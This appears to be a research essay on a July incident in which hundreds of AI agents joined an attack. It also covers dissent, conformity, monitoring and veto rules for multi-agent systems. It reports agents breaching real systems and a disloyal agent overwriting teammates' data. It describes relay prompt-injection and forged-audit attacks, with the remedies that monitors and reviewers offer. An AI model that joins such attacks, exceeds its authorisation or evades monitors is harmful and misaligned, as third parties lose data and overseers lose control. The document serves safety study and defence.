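The mass halt early on 12 July is a rough test of whether an agent's position matters, since the attack faded after losing its chief coordinators. But the halt also removed a large share of the other agents, so we can't tell whether losing the coordinators mattered more than the number of agents lost.

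The branching formula is harder to apply. Some agents adopted the goal of cheating before reading any messages, because their tasks were impossible. They would count as new adopters even though no one had persuaded them, so an estimate of R based on the board's growth would be too high.

Comparing the two models gives a small hint of whether copies of one model tend to decide alike. The search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,074 transcripts from OpenAI's internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore accounted for about a tenth of these agents, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of the attackers. If these rounded shares are right, around 35 of the 122 Sol agents joined the attack, compared with around 665 of the 1,074 others. The two models may therefore have differed in how readily they joined, though different budgets or starting times could also explain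 the gap. Wijk and colleagues don't make this comparison.

Neither they nor OpenAI report most of the quantities that the calculations need.

| Quantity | What the July reports give |
|---|---|
| How few agents could have completed the attack | Which agents made the main discoveries, but not who could have replaced them |
| Each agent's threshold | Times of joining and some stated reasons, but not how many active peers an agent needed to see |
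| Contacts and chance of adoption | Totals for users, messages and attackers, but no rate of adoption per message read |
| Share that refused | A few individual cases |
| Correlation between copies | No comparison of copies that faced the same choice separately |

### "Others will do it anyway"

An agent that considers an attack wrong might still join because it believes its refusal would change nothing. As far as outcomes go, that belief can be nearly correct. When any of 700 agents can act alone and each refuses with a probability of 0.99, one agent's choice changes the outcome only if the other 699 all refuse, which has a probability of about 0.0009. In the team of ten that needs everyone, the same belief would be badly mistaken, because a refusal changes the outcome if the other nine comply, which has a probability of about 0.39.

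The excuse also fails when the amount of harm depends on how many agents take part. By the time hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, one more agent would not have changed whether a breach occurred, but it could still have copied another private repository or deleted a server that the others had left alone.

Philosophers have long debated what follows when the excuse is true. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, gives the example of a beautiful lawn that will be ruined if enough people take a shortcut across it. One crossing makes no difference, yet each person seems to have a reason not to cross. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why such cases trouble consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If no single crossing makes a difference, they seem unable to condemn any of the crossings that together ruin the lawn. Glover (1975),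 in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several related arguments, and admits that it is hard to rebut for anyone who thinks only consequences matter.

One reply is still based on consequences but counts small probabilities of making a difference. If an attack would harm a million people and one agent's compliance has a 0.0009 chance of being decisive, complying adds about 900 victims on average. This reply is strong when the outcome is uncertain but weak when substitutes are practically guaranteed. If each of the 700 agents refused with a probability of 0.9, the chance that one agent's choice was decisive would be so small that complying would add almost nothing to the expected harm, even if the attack were enormous.

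Another reply is that each participant is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager. The villagers are just as hungry, and it would be absurd to say the bandits had stopped doing wrong. This reply works well for harms that add up from small contributions, but it is less convincing when one agent does the whole job and another would otherwise have done the same.

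Other philosophers deny that an act has to make a difference to be wrong. Some object to taking part in a group that does harm together, although they have to explain why leaving the group matters if the harm would be the same. Others appeal to fairness. The notes for Pomona College's philosophy course *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) point out that unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. This objection fits a person who crosses the lawn while everyone else walks round it, but it fits the July attack less well because most of the agents that had been on the board for hours were not refraining from it.

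Glover suggests that acts of moral independence also help to create a climate with less social pressure. An agent's refusal could do this only if other agents learned of it, so a silent exit wouldn't.

When the agents are copies of one model, "the others will do it anyway" may be true only because every copy reasons the same way and assumes the others will take part. One copy's refusal can't change what the rest decide, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy should nevertheless choose as if it were deciding for all of them. However, a developer that trains the model to reject this excuse changes every copy's decision at once, which may stop an attack that a single refusal would not have stopped.

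## Can one agent's objection change what the others do?

An agent that objects openly, rather than just dropping out, may change how other agents act. In two experiments on people, most participants resisted pressure to conform or obey when one or two others dissented. Language models respond less predictably to dissent. AI agents have sometimes warned and restrained one another, but mostly over requests from outsiders rather than a goal the group itself was pursuing.

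### Dissent among people

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in the room were actors, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Participants followed the group about 32 per cent of the time, although the right answer was easy to see. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

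The effect of an objection also depends on what the dissenter says. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) recounts a 1969 study by the psychologists Allen and Levine, in which a partner who gave the participant's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question tested. A dissenter who gave a more extreme answer reduced it on only some types. An objection may therefore work best on someone who privately agrees with it, as the agent that dropped its email in July partly did.

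Stanley Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, studied harmful acts instead of wrong answers. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 participants without peers, 26 continued to the highest level. In another version, each participant worked with two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210 volts, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the highest level.

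In Milgram's experiment, two of the three people giving the shocks refused. The same share of agents on the July message board would have been about 800. Milgram's refusers also refused in front of the participant, whereas the July agent that stayed out of the attack apparently told nobody. One authority pressured Milgram's participants and their peers opposed it, but in July the pressure came from peers, so an objector would have had to oppose the group.

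Copies of one model differ from people in other ways. A person with an ally may be less afraid of looking foolish, but it is unclear whether anything similar affects a language model. An objection from a copy is also weaker evidence than one from a second person, because the copies had the same training. But if most of the copies have set aside the same doubt, one objection might revive it in many of them at once.

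### Do language models need an ally?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* repeats Asch's comparison on twelve language models. Each model saw answers from seven peers, and the experimenters varied how many of them were right. On average, models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time when no peer was right and 14.1 per cent when one was, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger models conformed slightly less when one peer was right, but five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, conformed more. The largest increase was 9.6 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B.

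Without an ally, the models already conformed much less than Asch's participants, so an ally had less conformity to reduce. They were also answering questions, not deciding whether to join an attack. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one dissenting agent will stop the others from conforming, especially if they run on a small, cheap model.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to their peers, but that ten peers often had no more effect than five, and sometimes had less. The models moved readily towards answers close to their own but hardly at all towards distant ones. If objections work the same way, an agent might persuade its peers to drop one step more easily than a whole plan. Dropping that step would help if it were essential, but otherwise the group could carry on with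 a slightly milder attack.

Facts about authorisation can matter more than the number of objectors. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, kept going in its replays until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Each incident involved a single agent, and the clues didn't come from a peer. Even so, the replays suggest the same factual objection could stop one model and not another.

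### Warnings in a network of 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human user. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and became active every few minutes. They could post on a forum, vote on posts, message one another and trade goods. Many had weeks of shared history.

In one test, the researchers sent an agent a message that looked like a relay game. It asked the agent to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used over 100 language model calls, at the users' expense. Because each agent chose the next recipient,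 a refusal by any one of them would have stopped the message from spreading further.

Another test shows that a group can vote down an agent that objects. The researchers manipulated one agent, Bob, into posting a false claim that an agent called Charlie was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents with low scores lose access to some tools on this platform, so an unpopular objection can limit what an agent is able to do. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether this agent lost access to any tools.

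But the agents also developed a defence. One began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its user's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the norms before facing any attack.

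This is the best evidence that a few agents' objections can spread. The manifesto had advantages the lone dissenter lacked. It stated a general rule, and many agents read it before they had to decide, whereas the dissenter was contradicting a discussion that had already gathered support. Agents who followed the manifesto were also doing what their users would want anyway. Stuck agents who followed a similar post on the July board would have had to give up their best hope of passing.

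Microsoft Research calls the warnings early signs and gives no figures for how much they reduced successful attacks. Some agents may have refused because they remembered an earlier attack, and only borrowed the manifesto's wording. Repeating the attacks with the manifesto hidden from half the agents would show how much it contributed.

### Passing on rules, and passing on suspicions

Agents can spread harmful rules through the same channels as protective ones. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and broad control of their computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One researcher persuaded Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to help write a constitution for the agents' chat server. The text was in an online file that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added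 harmful rules, and Ash acted on them, among other things by trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent without being told to.

In another case, an agent called Doug noticed a pattern of suspicious requests and warned a second agent, Mira. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to coordinate.

Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the different outcomes may reflect the models. The attacks also differed, since Ash had helped to write the document before it became harmful. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures that can happen, not measuring how often they do. Two agents agreeing to be careful also does not show that one agent could restrain hundreds.

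### A team with a disloyal member

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* tests whether a team can restrain one of its members. The team had six agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini: a coordinator, an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads. They had to simulate three families of random networks and write a scientific report. In six of the eleven runs, one agent, F, received a secret briefing that presented five distortions of the data as strict scientific standards. The experimenter disguised the distortions because the model refused direct instructions to commit fraud.

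| F's role | What the others did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The auditor questioned F's altered figures, then accepted them when F documented the change | The team accepted distorted results |
| Simulation lead (one run) | The coordinator demanded a correction six times, and the analyst left out F's data | An incomplete study |
| Simulation lead (another run) | The coordinator wrote a program to undo F's changes, and F wrote one to undo the team's | A running fight over the files, with later work on hold |
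| Auditor | Teammates reversed F's changes, and F repeatedly restored them | F's false data remained at the end |

When the other agents detected a distortion, they first objected, usually by citing the study's specification. F did not back down in any of the cases described. Objections mattered when another agent could act on them, as when the analyst refused to use F's data. When F was the auditor, the others objected just as clearly, but F could change everyone's code and kept doing so.

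The briefing told F to enforce its standards even if the coordinator objected, and to be suspicious of its teammates. F therefore behaved like an agent taking a principled stand, and in one run its refusal to correct its work in effect vetoed a third of the study. How firmly an agent refuses doesn't show whether it is right. The specification was a better guide because any agent could check it, though the auditor sometimes checked only that F had recorded a change, not whether the change was justified. The experiment had eleven runs on one model, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

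### A route to someone who can stop the work

The July agents ran unattended, and the one that considered reporting a breach found that it had no user to tell. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* each had a human owner they could reach by chat. They readily asked their owners for instructions, even when they were supposed to act on their own, and passed suspicious emails on to them. This suggests that agents will contact a human when doing so is easy, although these agents ran on different models from the July agents and had much less incentive to hide what they were doing. Giving the July agents a reporting tool might have helped, but this is untested.

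The remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic describe rely mainly on monitors, so they don't depend on an agent deciding to report. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it calls staff at any hour and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff saw suspicious activity and let the run continue. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if the staff called don't respond.

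Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In Anthropic's later checks, the company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviours from its incidents. But monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

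Human reviewers can dismiss a valid warning too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Escalating to a human is therefore only useful if the human has time to investigate and good reason to take the warning seriously.

### Stopping shared work while others consider an objection

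The agent that allowed 40 seconds for vetoes in July treated silence as consent. A safer default would be to hold a risky action until someone entitled to approve it had answered. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional "auto-review" mode that works roughly like this. Before an action that needs extra permissions runs, a second model examines it and either asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. OpenAI applied this reviewer to some of the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

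That test used actions agents had already taken, so it can't show what they would have done if the reviewer had blocked them. The July agents rarely gave up, and some would probably have looked for a way around the block. Still, a reviewer that delays each attempt gives humans more time to notice what the agents are doing.

There is less direct evidence for letting agents themselves halt shared work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a safety lead with authority over every file helped teams perform as well as single agents. The disloyal auditor shows the risk of giving similar power to the wrong agent. Neither study tried letting an agent pause work without being able to edit it, which would have stopped F from overwriting the simulations.

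Microsoft Research proposes limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, and quarantining messages that seem to be spreading themselves. Slowing messages helps only if someone uses the delay to check their claims. Microsoft Research's platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, and this did not prevent the campaign against Charlie.

### Permission to give up

An agent with an impossible task is more likely to accept an objection if stopping doesn't count as failure. One of Anthropic's incidents gives some support for this. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. An accepted way to stop might have prevented the break-in, though Anthropic had not yet studied that incident as closely as the others.

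In another incident, an internal research model abandoned its attack once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Permission to stop is therefore probably not enough for a model with a strong tendency to persist.

Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm that each exercise has a solution, state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet is simulated.

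Training on flawed tasks may also affect how models behave later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The result supports removing such tasks from training, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent with an honest way to give up would listen to an objecting peer.

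If agents got full credit for answering "this task is impossible", they could use that answer to avoid tasks that are merely hard. Developers often don't know which tasks are impossible, as with the unsolved exercises in July.

### Training agents to decline their peers' goals

Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to refuse instructions that conflict with what their users want. OpenAI plans training with a similar aim, against unauthorised instructions from other agents, but its account of the incident includes no results for that training.

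Anthropic reports that, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a substantial improvement, but before doing harm the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. The scenario also recreates a single-agent incident, so it tests whether a model restrains itself, not whether it resists its peers or listens to one that objects. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

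### When objections do harm

If any agent can stop shared work, mistakes add up. Suppose each of ten agents wrongly objects to 2 per cent of harmless actions, and that their mistakes are independent. The team would then block

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of its harmless actions. With 700 agents, it would block almost all of them.

Requiring two objections reduces the problem but makes real warnings less effective. The table assumes ten agents that each recognise a harmful action 30 per cent of the time.

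| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 18% | 97% |
| Two objections are needed | 1.6% | 85% |

The second rule may be better for ordinary work, but the first may be worth its delays when an action could do irreversible damage, particularly if an objection only pauses the action until a human has looked at it. Copies of one model will catch less harm than shown in the table because they tend to miss the same things.

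Attackers can also forge objections, which was easy on the July board until agents began signing their messages. Signatures would not have stopped another of Microsoft Research's attacks, in which one attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told the targeted agent the same story about an audit and referred it to the other two for confirmation. Many targeted agents disclosed private information, though one refused, saying that "a chorus is not a credential". Three such agents could also satisfy a rule that requires two objections.

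The campaign against Charlie was itself a false warning. If agents in a network are made to take warnings seriously, they could exclude an innocent agent. False warnings can also reach people, as when agents on the same platform forwarded invented security alerts to their users. Staff who receive many false alerts may become slower to act on a real one.

Anderson's worry that distrustful agents become harder to correct has some indirect support. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* finds that methods that make models resist wrong peers also make them less open to peers that are right. F had much the same problem, since it distrusted its teammates and so kept its mistaken standards despite six demands for a correction.

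Agents would avoid some of this by treating permissions and objections differently. A peer's GO should never be enough to authorise a risky action, but a peer's STOP can be a good reason to pause and ask whoever is in charge. A wrong or forged objection usually causes a delay, whereas acting on a false GO may cause irreversible damage.
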